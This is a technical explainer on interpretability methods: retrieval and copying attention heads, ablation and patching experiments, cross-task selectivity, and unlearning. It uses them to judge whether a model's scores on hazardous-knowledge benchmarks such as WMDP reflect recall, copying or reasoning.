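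When a dangerous-capability benchmark includes worked examples in the prompt, removing "induction heads" may lower the score because the model can no longer infer the task from the examples. A researcher could mistake this drop for evidence that the model had been copying answers.

### Finding one sentence in a long text

Repeated random tokens are unlike the documents in a test such as ProtocolQA. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for copying heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they inserted a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. One needle was that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They checked that the models could not answer from stored knowledge.

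A head scores for a token in the needle if the model is producing that token and the head gives its largest attention weight to the same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set for which head $h$ does this, the retrieval score is

$$R_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They classed heads with an average above 0.1 as retrieval heads. These made up about 3–6% of the heads in every model they examined, from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families.

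A head's retrieval score does not show how the head found the right place. Once the model has written the first few words of the needle, an induction head can score highly by finding the latest word in the needle and attending to the word after it. A head may therefore be both an induction head and a retrieval head.

A model's retrieval heads seem to stay mostly the same after further training. Heads' retrieval scores in a base model had correlations above 0.8 with their scores in versions adapted for chat or longer texts, while correlations between models from different families were below 0.1. A list of retrieval heads from a base model is a reasonable starting point for its chat version, but a researcher would need a new list for another family.

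Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's result on the needle test below 50 points. Disabling random heads did much less harm. The models still wrote fluently, but their answers included claims that were not in the text, such as that going to the beach was the best thing to do. With fewer heads disabled, a model might give only part of the answer, mentioning the sandwich but not the park.

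Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral 7B Instruct on questions about recent news articles, whose content the model could not have learned in training. Disabling retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, by 9.2% in one comparison and 23.1% in another. Disabling random heads made no significant difference. So the heads found with artificial needles also matter for more realistic documents, although the model kept much of its ability to answer without them.

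The same model was also tested on MMLU, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the multi-step questions of MuSiQue. Disabling retrieval heads had little effect when the model had to answer immediately, but clearly lowered its performance when it reasoned in text first (chain of thought). In typical errors, the model overlooked important information in the question and made something up.

The MMLU result helps interpret WMDP, which has the same format. Disabling the heads that Wu and colleagues found with needle-in-a-haystack tests does not seem to have stopped the model from carrying the letter of its chosen option to the output. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, so it would need checking in others. The GSM8K result is weaker evidence, because those problems are hard to solve without written steps and the score may already have been too low to fall much.

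### Copying words and copying meanings

Induction scores and retrieval scores both reward exact copying. A model that reads "ninety degrees" in a guest book and chooses the option "90 °C" has taken the answer from the text without repeating any token. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models have separate heads for this kind of copying.

They reasoned that a head carrying a whole word should help the model predict more than the next token. "Waxwing", the name of a bird, consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Their clean prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and a final "w". In the altered prompt, different random tokens replace the whole first half, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers take a head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the clean run and patch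 it into the same place in the altered run:

$$\text{concept score}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \Big[ P(c_2 \mid \text{altered};\ a_h \leftarrow a_h^{\text{clean}}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{altered}) \Big]$$

Here $C$ is a set of 1,024 names and other terms, each several tokens long, and $c_2$ is a term's second token ("ax" in the example). At the patched position, the next token is "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely carries information about a token further ahead. To find heads that copy one token at a time, Feucht and colleagues used random tokens instead of names and measured the effect on the next token.

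In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the rankings of token-copying and concept-copying heads had few top heads in common. Token-copying heads attended to the next token, while concept-copying heads tended to attend to the end of a word, where models usually hold information about the whole word. Some heads also helped to predict random tokens further ahead, but the largest such effect was at most a third as large as for real names. The heads therefore seem to carry meaningful units rather than arbitrary runs of tokens.

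To compare the effects of removing concept-copying and token-copying heads, the researchers gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list. Depending on the task, the second list repeated the first or gave translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama 2 7B, mean-ablating concept-copying heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Ablating token-copying heads ruined the copying of nonsense tokens but had little effect on the other tasks. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either set of heads was enough. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, but the results of removing token-copying heads from Pythia were less clear.

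With 32 token-copying heads removed, Llama 2 7B paraphrased sentences that it had previously copied word for word. Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form with the same intended meaning. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient with a brain injury might read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

Concept-copying heads mostly carry the meaning of a word, while function-vector heads mostly carry the operation to perform on it, such as translating it into English. Patching concept-copying heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt made Llama 2 7B write "child" in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the language of the answer to English and kept its meaning. The division is not clean, since in both Llama models the head with the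 highest concept score also had the highest function-vector score.

These results make an unchanged benchmark score after ablation weaker evidence that the model was not relying on retrieval. Wang ablated thirty heads in GPT-2 small, including backup heads, which stopped nearly all copying of random tokens. But benchmark documents are written in ordinary language, so a model that can no longer copy exact tokens may still be able to use the meaning of the text to find the answer. The retrieval score also misses heads that supply the content of a paraphrase, because it only credits a head when the token it attends to is the one the model writes.

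### Retrieval while the model is writing

A list of copying heads can also mislead if the active heads change from one token to the next. Wu and colleagues found 12 retrieval heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, and 36 in a long-context version of Yi 6B, that were active on at least part of the needle (the sentence to be retrieved) in every context tested. The weaker heads were active only in some contexts. One head might respond to "eating a sandwich" and another to "in Dolores Park", which would explain why a model can retrieve only half of the sentence after some heads are removed.

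In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked retrieval over the course of longer answers. They scattered up to ten records, each giving a city and a score, through passages of about 10,000 tokens and asked two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, how many records there were. Both models can either give the total at once or write out their reasoning first.

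When the models answered at once, some heads spread their attention over many records at the moment of answering. Shan and colleagues score this broad retrieval by

$$B_h = \frac{M_h\, e^{H_h}}{N}, \qquad H_h = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_{hj} \log p_{hj}$$

$M_h$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to all $N$ records, and $p_{hj}$ is the fraction of that share that goes to record $j$. The factor $e^{H_h}$ is effectively the number of records the head attends to. With ten records, a head that divides 60% of its attention evenly among them scores 0.6, while a head that gives the whole 60% to one record scores 0.06.

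When the models reasoned in text, they usually listed the records one by one, and certain heads attended to each record just before the model named it. In one example, about 90% of a Qwen head's attention to the ten records went to the next one to be named. Shan and colleagues score this targeted retrieval by the share of a head's attention that goes to the next record. Unlike Wu and colleagues' measure, this score does not require the model to repeat the token the head attends to.

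Shan and colleagues removed these heads in the original counting task and in two variants of it. In one variant, the model had to find the record at a given position, such as the seventh. In the other, it had to count only the records of one category, cities or flowers. For the variants, they ranked the heads on one set of passages and tested them on others. They set the outputs of the top heads to zero partway through the model's reasoning and kept them at zero as it continued. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model named the correct next record.

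| Model and task | Heads removed | Intact | Targeted heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, find a record | 128 | 100.0 | 10.9 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, count a category | 128 | 94.8 | 16.5 | 91.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, find a record | 8 | 97.0 | 44.7 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, count a category | 8 | 69.4 | 17.6 | 53.6 |

The random heads came from the same layers as the targeted ones. The contrast between 10.9% and 98.1% is one of the clearest in this literature, but both figures concern a single step in the model's list, not the share of questions Qwen answered correctly. The intervention was also large, removing 128 of the model's 1,152 heads, or one ninth.

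For the original counting task, Shan and colleagues tested ten cases per model, removing the copying heads just before the model named its last record. With 128 heads removed, Qwen named that record correctly in 40% of cases, compared with 90% after random removals, and it got the total wrong every time. Random removals also made the total wrong in about 37% of cases, so part of the effect on the total was not specific to retrieval.

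With 64 heads removed, Qwen still named the last record correctly in at least 90% of cases but got every total wrong. Removing random heads instead left 87% of totals correct. Once the model had named the last record, it had no more records to find in the passage, so the heads probably also help with a later step, such as ending the list or reading the total from it.

The remaining heads may also adapt. When Shan and colleagues removed small groups of heads from Qwen, they noticed that some heads in later layers attended more strongly to the next record. They did not test whether this stronger attention kept the model's answers correct, but it could help explain why removing a few heads had so little effect on the next record. It resembles the self-repair other researchers have found in shorter tasks.

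Heads selected in one mode may also be the wrong ones to remove in another. When the models answered immediately, removing the top broad-retrieval heads at the answer changed the count by an average of 54.5% of the true number in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads. The same kind of ablation had weaker and less consistent effects on the two variant tasks. The models had answered only 13–29% of those questions correctly before ablation, which left little room for a drop.

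### When reasoning depends on copying

In the counting task, the passage did not state the total. A model had to find each record, count it only once, and keep track of its progress. Finding records is retrieval, but keeping track is a computation that also works on new passages. Removing the retrieval heads still made all ten totals wrong in both models.

Shan and colleagues have some evidence of the tracking itself. In lists where the model did not number the records, they transplanted the internal states from one item into the item before it. For example, if the model had just named its third record, they replaced that item's states with those from the fourth. The model then skipped ahead and named the fifth record in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma. When they put back the item's own states as a control, the model skipped ahead in none of the trials with Qwen and two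 with Gemma. The transplanted states therefore affected which record the model named next, but they also contained information about the record itself, so they may not be a pure counter.

To separate finding the records from giving the total, they also held the model's written list fixed and erased its internal representations of the records in the passage. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Erasing the representations of the list instead cut accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. By the time the model gives its total, it relies on its own list rather than the passage.

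A researcher who saw only the collapse after the ablation might conclude that the model had been copying its answers, when it had been copying the information it used to work them out. Wu and colleagues' chain-of-thought experiment could be misread in the same way. A model solving a mathematics problem has to refer back to the numbers in the question and to its own earlier steps, and it will fail without them however well it reasons. A model reading network records during a simulated attack also has to refer back to what it has read.

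In the earlier example of the hut at 2,100 metres, suppose the old guest book is still in the prompt. A model that computes the boiling point has to fetch the 2,100 from the question before it can subtract seven degrees, while a model that copies the answer has to fetch the 90 from the guest book. Removing every copying head would break both, and the two drops in score could look identical.

Finding out which number the heads carry would be more informative. The researcher can do this with activation patching, by changing the guest book's figure in one pair of prompts and the altitude in another, and looking for the heads that respond to each change. Suppose the model still answers 93 °C after the researcher removes the heads that carry the guest book's figure, but fails without the heads that carry the altitude. The researcher could then rule out copying from the guest book, provided no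 backup heads had taken over. Recall would remain possible, because a model that had memorized the boiling point at 2,100 metres would also need to read the altitude to look it up.

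## Components shared across tasks and components specific to one

Removing a model's copying heads can break both copying and reasoning, so damage to one task does not show what the heads do. A researcher can learn more by measuring how the same ablation affects other tasks. If heads chosen on biology questions are just as necessary for history questions, they are probably not where the model stores its knowledge of biology.

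### Reading a cross-task table

The researcher chooses a set of heads for each task, ablates one set at a time and measures the drop in accuracy on every task. This invented table gives the drops in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Boiling points | Train timetables | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, chosen on boiling points | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Set B, chosen on train timetables | 26 | 28 | 24 |
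| Random heads from the same layers | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Set A looks specific to its task and Set B looks shared. To put a number on this, let $D_{S,u}$ be the damage that removing set $S$ does to task $u$. If $S$ was chosen on task $t$ and there are $n$ tasks, its selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity}(S) = D_{S,t} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{u \neq t} D_{S,u}$$

For Set A this is 30 − 2.5 = 27.5 points, and for Set B it is 28 − 25 = 3.

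The boiling-point questions are fragile. The bottom row shows that removing any heads lowers the score by about six points. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) therefore subtracts the drop caused by removing matched random heads. With that correction, Set A's selectivity falls to 22.5 and Set B's rises to 5.5. The conclusion still holds here, but it might not if the two sets were closer in selectivity.

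Comparing the lists of heads takes less compute than running the extra ablations. Two random sets of $a$ and $b$ heads from a model with $N$ heads share $ab/N$ heads on average, so a much larger overlap suggests that the tasks rely on some of the same components, though it does not guarantee that removing either set will affect both tasks in the same way. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched several models for heads whose removal imitates a particular language disorder. Sets found for the same disorder on two different tasks had heads in common, but removing the set found on one task rarely produced the intended impairment on the other.

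### Finding five heads among a thousand

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, by Bair, Xu and colleagues, is especially relevant because one of its tests is WMDP. In six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers looked for heads that matter for school mathematics (GSM8K), Python coding (MBPP), swearing and rhyming.

In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating each head in turn takes 1,024 runs of the test, and repeating the search after each choice until there are five heads takes 5,120. Bair and colleagues instead ablated a random group of heads in each run and worked out afterwards which heads were responsible for the low scores. They assumed that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up, so the accuracy in run $i$ is

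$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with nothing ablated, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if run $i$ ablated head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the effect of ablating head $j$. The error $\varepsilon_i$ absorbs any interactions between heads. A hundred runs cannot determine 1,024 unknowns, so the researchers used the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes non-zero effects. With $M$ runs, it minimizes

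$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|$$

The heads to test are the five with the most negative values of $x_j$. In the search for Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics heads, each of 100 runs removed about 20 heads, so each head was removed in only about two runs. Suppose most runs score about 75%, but two score 45% and 50% and have one removed head in common. Attributing both low scores to that head then incurs the smallest penalty.

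The table shows accuracy, in per cent, before and after zeroing five heads, with a separate set of five for each test.

| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, ablated | MBPP, intact | MBPP, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | 10.1 | 32.2 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 24.8 | 46.2 | 35.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 37.8 | 58.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | 22.1 | 37.6 | 2.7 |
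| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | 22.5 | 36.0 | 0.0 |

These ablations lowered the average of four general tests by only 0.2 to 3.7 points. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by about 6 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on MMLU. GSM8K is therefore one of the fragile tasks, but its fragility is far too small to explain the results in the table.

Removing just one or two heads often caused most of the drop in performance. In one search on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the top head lowered the GSM8K score by 28 points, and removing all five lowered it by 48. A single head accounted for 82% of the model's swearing. The loss in coding was more spread out, at 1.4 points for the first head and 16 for all five.

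In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the heads found with GSM8K word problems also lowered accuracy on plain sums by 60 points, which suggests that the model uses these heads for arithmetic in general. In Llama 3.2 1B, ablating the heads found with GSM8K barely changed accuracy on plain sums (51.7% before, 49.7% after).

The mathematics results from Bair and colleagues don't clearly support their conclusion that capabilities are more localized in larger models. The smallest Llama lost 69% of its original GSM8K score, the middle one 62% and the largest 52%. Among the Qwen models, the 7-billion-parameter one lost the most.

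The evidence for specificity also has two weaknesses. Before choosing the five heads, the researchers excluded those whose ablation damaged performance on many tasks, so the five look more specific than heads chosen without that filter would. The detailed results also omit how ablating the mathematics heads affects coding and how ablating the coding heads affects mathematics. *CASS* (2026) scores each head by how far its contribution to a task exceeds its average contribution across all tasks. It found moderate overlap between the top heads for mathematics and coding, but little overlap for many other pairs of tasks.

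### Universal heads

The researchers call the heads they set aside "universal heads". They found these heads in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, usually in the first two layers. The next table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores with one universal head removed at a time (layers and heads are numbered from 0).

| Task | Intact | Layer 0, head 31 | Layer 1, head 29 | Layer 1, head 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
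| GSM8K | 78.5 | 69.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Plain sums | 85.3 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 68.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 68.0 | 63.6 | 23.2 | 67.8 |
| WMDP biology | 72.5 | 71.0 | 25.1 | 72.6 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 45.9 | 44.2 | 27.6 | 46.2 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

"Universal" is a slight exaggeration, since none of the three heads matters much for rhyming. Head 31 in layer 1 is essential for mathematics, but removing it doesn't change the model's scores on MMLU and WMDP. If the table had contained only mathematics and coding, this head would have looked as universal as head 29.

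Removing head 29 caused failures that had little to do with any subject. The model gave every option of a multiple-choice question an extremely low probability, often repeated one sentence of its working on GSM8K, and answered every MBPP problem with the same function for detecting prime numbers. Head 31 in layer 0 attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. This pattern is common and may give a head a default place to attend when no other token is relevant.

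All of these are zero ablations. Bair and colleagues compared zero ablation with mean ablation for the mathematics heads but report no such comparison for the universal heads, so some of the damage there may come from zeros the model doesn't normally encounter.

### One head and all of WMDP

The same search found almost nothing for WMDP in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the five best candidate heads for each subject lowered biology from 72.5% to 72.0%, chemistry from 53.2% to 50.0% and cybersecurity from 45.9% to 43.3%. Chemistry and cybersecurity lost only about an eighth of their margin above the 25% expected from guessing. The candidates also depended on the search method, as the one-at-a-time search and the main compressed-sensing search chose completely different heads for biology.

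The search covered only attention heads, so it would miss facts stored in the MLPs, and backup heads could compensate for the five that were removed. The result therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is absent or spread over many heads.

The effect was much larger in Llama 3.2 3B. Removing one of its 672 heads, head 14 in layer 0, lowered its WMDP scores from 64.5% to 23.4% in biology, from 45.1% to 24.8% in chemistry and from 40.7% to 25.6% in cybersecurity. A researcher who measured only these scores might conclude that the model stores hazardous knowledge in that head.

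But MMLU also fell to chance, from 60.4% to 23.7%, while GSM8K lost only 1.3 points and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, gained 0.4. ARC Challenge is also multiple-choice, but the usual evaluation software scores it by comparing the probabilities of the written-out answers, whereas on MMLU and WMDP the model has to name a letter. The head therefore probably helps the model connect an answer with its letter. Removing one head in Llama 3.2 1B had much the same effect.

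Bair and colleagues also read this as a head for the multiple-choice format rather than for hazardous knowledge. They suggest that heads for specific knowledge may appear only in larger models, though the tiny drops in Llama 3.1 8B support this only weakly. Rerunning the ablation on the fill-in version of WMDP's biology questions would test directly whether the head serves format or knowledge. If the model still rated the right answer highest without having to name a letter, its knowledge would have survived the ablation.

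### Extracting facts from company filings

Many tasks also require reading a document. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026), built eight fact-extraction tasks from 10-K filings, the annual reports that American companies submit to the financial regulator. For each task, they ranked the heads of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by how strongly each head acts as a retrieval head for the question. They then ablated the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

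Within each model, the damage spread broadly across the tasks. The researchers compared models using $R^2$, the share of the variation in one set of measurements that another set accounts for. After they controlled for the number of heads removed, the damage from removing a task's heads in one model accounted for only 2–15% of the variation in that damage in another. The models were more alike in which tasks collapsed, with an $R^2$ of 18–59%. Some tasks therefore seem inherently fragile, like the boiling-point questions in the invented table.

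The heads carry information about the answer. Restoring their normal outputs after the ablation recovered much or nearly all of the lost log-probability, whereas restoring the outputs of random, low-ranked or same-layer heads did not. However, all eight tasks require the model to find a fact in a filing and repeat it. The spread of damage across tasks shows that the model uses shared components for this, but a model that could do nothing else with a filing would show the same pattern.

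The same kind of head can look task-specific when different tasks are compared. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), removing retrieval heads severely damaged retrieval from the prompt but hardly affected recall of stored facts, such as which country a city is in. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found differences even among tasks that all involve reading documents. Heads' retrieval scores were much less similar between question answering and citing the right document than between different question-answering tasks.

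### Content and structure in everyday reasoning

Researchers can vary one problem, rather than compare whole tasks, to see which of the changes a head responds to. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) did this with short everyday scenarios. In one, a painting is north of Ali, he turns around, and the model must choose whether the painting is now north or south of him. The answer is north, because turning around doesn't change his location.

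For each scenario, they wrote three versions that change the relation and therefore the right answer, for example by putting the painting south of Ali. Three other versions change an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. The effect of patching a head's output from one of these versions into the original scenario $p$ is

$$\Delta_a = \text{LD}(p) - \text{LD}(p;\ h \leftarrow h_a), \qquad \Delta_c = \text{LD}(p) - \text{LD}(p;\ h \leftarrow h_c)$$

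LD is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, $h_a$ is the head's output when the relation changes, and $h_c$ is its output when only the irrelevant detail changes. Content-sensitive heads are those whose average $\Delta_c$ most exceeds their average $\Delta_a$, and abstraction-sensitive heads are those with the largest difference in the other direction. To save computation, the researchers estimated these effects from each head's direct contribution to the logits, which leaves out the head's effects through later layers.

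Studdiford and Lupyan mainly measured how closely a model's answers resembled those of 142 people. Gemma 4 12B got 61% of the scenarios right, compared with 71% for the participants. Zeroing its content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the resemblance, while zeroing its abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than zeroing random heads did. They conclude that the model, like people, mostly reasons by matching patterns tied to particular content.

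If that also held for a dangerous-capability benchmark, it would count against general competence, because a competent model should ignore irrelevant changes. But resemblance to people doesn't measure accuracy. Removing content-sensitive heads also reduced the model's accuracy more than removing the others did, but the statistical evidence for this was much weaker ($t$ = 2.07 for the comparison with abstraction-sensitive heads, against 13.85 for resemblance). DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers did not ablate, got 90% and 87% of the scenarios right and resembled people less.

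In the hut question, changing the altitude changes the right answer, so a head would be labeled abstraction-sensitive even if it only retrieved "3,000" from the prompt. A head that combines the relation with the objects could respond strongly to both kinds of change and so belong to neither group.

### Heads whose removal improves a score

A cross-task table can also contain negative damage, meaning that ablating a component improves the score. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for this in three models with about 3 billion parameters. They ablated every head separately, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and tried ablating all 175 combinations of one to three of those heads. They then tested the best combination on questions not used in the search.

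Accuracy rose in all twelve model-test pairings. On plain sums, SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5% and Llama 3.2 3B from 68.0% to 74.3%. Some gains are too small to trust individually, such as SmolLM3's 1.6 points on MBPP, which is eight extra problems out of 500.

Nguyen and colleagues propose an explanation based on a much simpler attention model with three heads. It learns two tasks that share an input signal, which task A should ignore and task B should use with weight $a$. The model has to use the same weight $w$ for both, so the errors due to this signal are

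$$R_A = w^2, \qquad R_B = (w-a)^2$$

Training on both tasks equally gives the compromise $w = a/2$, with an error of $a^2/4$ on each. The researchers prove that training from small random weights concentrates the signal in a single head, and that with probability 4/9 this head carries nothing else important. Removing it then sets $w$ to about zero, which eliminates task A's error and quadruples task B's to $a^2$.

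The paper did not report whether the gains in the real models came at the expense of other tasks, so the explanation is untested for those models. The gains do show that an intact model's score is not an upper limit on what its weights can do. They also make selectivity harder to judge, because a head can hinder one task and help another, and averaging the two effects would make the head seem to have little effect.

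### Bottlenecks and shared reading heads

A skill is not necessarily narrow because it depends on a few critical heads, even if removing five heads out of 1,024 halves a mathematics score. Two of the heads that matter most for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B were already known from earlier work on arithmetic, which Bair and colleagues cite. One mainly attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The model needs both numbers whether it calculates the answer or recalls a memorized sum, so removing these heads does not show which method it uses. Bair and colleagues also found that keeping the critical heads and removing most of the others led to poor performance, so much of the computation happens outside the critical heads.

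Copying heads can also be bottlenecks. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested heads from Gemma 4 31B on non-language tasks. The same head mattered most for copying binary strings and for adding binary numbers, and it behaves as a copying head on English text.

Dependence on shared heads does not by itself show general competence, because a model that had memorized every answer would need to read the question and the answer labels just as much as one that worked the answers out. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* identified three heads in Llama 3.2 3B that were important for all six tasks it tested, which included addition, logic and multiple-choice science. One mostly attends to the start of the text. Another attends to whatever the task is about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in the names task. The third attends unusually strongly to the answer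 labels in multiple-choice questions.

Disabling heads that several tasks share can damage other tasks more than the one the heads are named for. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) disabled 15 retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The average score on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam that comes without documents, fell from 29.3% to 7.0%, while reading comprehension fell only from 41.8 to 32.4. The German exam score was 1.25%, far below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and the drop is weak evidence of whether it had been retrieving or reasoning.

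A better table would keep the reading demands the same and vary what the model has to do with the information. In the hut example, one column could ask for the altitude given in the question and another for the boiling point at that altitude, with the wording and answer format otherwise the same. If removing a set of heads lowered accuracy only on the boiling-point question, a failure to read the altitude or name an answer letter could not explain the drop. The heads would then have to contribute to the step from altitude to temperature, though that step could still be a lookup.

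## Recall of stored knowledge in hazardous-knowledge tests

A closed-book question comes with no reference text, so the model has to recall the relevant fact from its weights. But recall is only one of several steps between reading the question and producing an answer letter, and damage to any of these steps lowers the score.

### From the question to the letter

Suppose the hut question has four bare temperatures as its options, and a model has memorized the boiling point at 3,000 metres. It first has to assemble the subject. "Water", "boil" and "3,000 metres" sit at different positions in the prompt, and attention heads bring them together. An MLP can then supply the fact. In a simple MLP, each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream $x$ and writes a fixed vector in proportion to its response:

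$$m(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

If $k_i$ matches water boiling at 3,000 metres, $v_i$ can carry "90 °C". (A real fact is probably spread over many neurons.)

The model now has to find the matching option. It reads from left to right, so its representation at the letter B contains no information about the temperature printed after that letter. It has to make the match later, and at the word "Answer:" it must work out which letter belongs to the matching option. Attention heads then move that letter to the output.

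The best-known evidence for the recall step comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Using causal tracing, a form of denoising, they gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back "Seattle". Restoring the outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name had a large effect, and so did restoring the outputs of later attention layers at the end of the prompt. They concluded that the MLPs recall facts about the subject and that attention then carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

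Two later studies examined how a model chooses the letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads and MLPs in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, turns knowledge of the right option into its letter. Some of the heads seemed to identify the letter by its place in the list, such as second, but this explanation held only partly when the researchers randomized the labels. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues traced the choice of letter to attention in a few middle layers, after which a small number of heads made that letter more probable.

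These studies suggest that recall and letter selection depend on at least partly different components. They don't show that a model that uses its MLPs is only recalling stored facts, since a computed answer also starts from recalled facts.

### A lost letter and an intact fact

Suppose an ablation breaks only the link between the answer options and their letters. Before the ablation, the logits of A, B, C and D were 1, 3, 2 and 0. Afterwards, all four are 1.5, so the probability of B falls from 64% to 25%. If the logits become equal on every question, the benchmark score falls to chance.

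In the fill-in format, the evaluator does not ask for a letter. If "90 °C" had an average log-probability of −0.8 per token before the ablation and the next best temperature had −1.9, both figures could stay the same after it. The boiling point would still be stored in the model, although the multiple-choice score would suggest that the model had no stored knowledge.

Something like this probably happened when Bair and colleagues removed a single head from Llama 3.2 3B.

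Another useful control is to state the answer in the prompt. For example, the evaluator adds "Water boils at 90 °C at this hut" and leaves the question and options unchanged. If the ablated model still chooses the wrong letter, it has a problem with reading or letter selection, though its stored knowledge may also be damaged. If it answers correctly only with the added sentence, the ablation more likely damaged recall than reading or letter selection.

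### Training a model to lose a subject

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge. It also tests whether that knowledge can be separated from the model's other knowledge. If an intervention removes hazardous knowledge and leaves the rest, the two can't depend on exactly the same parts of the model in the same way.

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method together with WMDP. In the first version of the paper it was called CUT, and it shifted a model's activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent ignorance. To find that direction, they subtracted the activations for "You are an expert at" a topic from those for "You are a novice at" it. A revised version of the paper replaced CUT with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which uses a random direction $u$ instead:

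$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|M(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\big\|^2$$

Here $M$ gives the activations at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and $M_0$ gives those of the original model. The texts $x_f$ are about the hazardous topic, and the texts $x_r$ are about other topics. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a vector unrelated to its content, and $c$ sets how far. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps activations on other text close to their original values.

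The training did not use WMDP's questions. Li and colleagues used biology papers and cybersecurity documents from GitHub as the hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as the other text. They left out chemistry because they were less sure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for CUT and three earlier methods.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
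|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, intact | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| Yi-34B, intact | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Whether hazardous knowledge can be removed without damaging general knowledge evidently depends on the removal method. CUT eliminated nearly all of the WMDP score above chance and lowered the MMLU score by 1.5 points. SSD lowered Zephyr's biology score by 10 points and its MMLU score by 17, so a researcher who had tried only SSD might have concluded that the two kinds of knowledge were inseparable.

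MMLU uses the same letter format as WMDP, so CUT can't have broken letter selection in general. It could still have broken letter selection on hazardous questions, where the activations are no longer normal.

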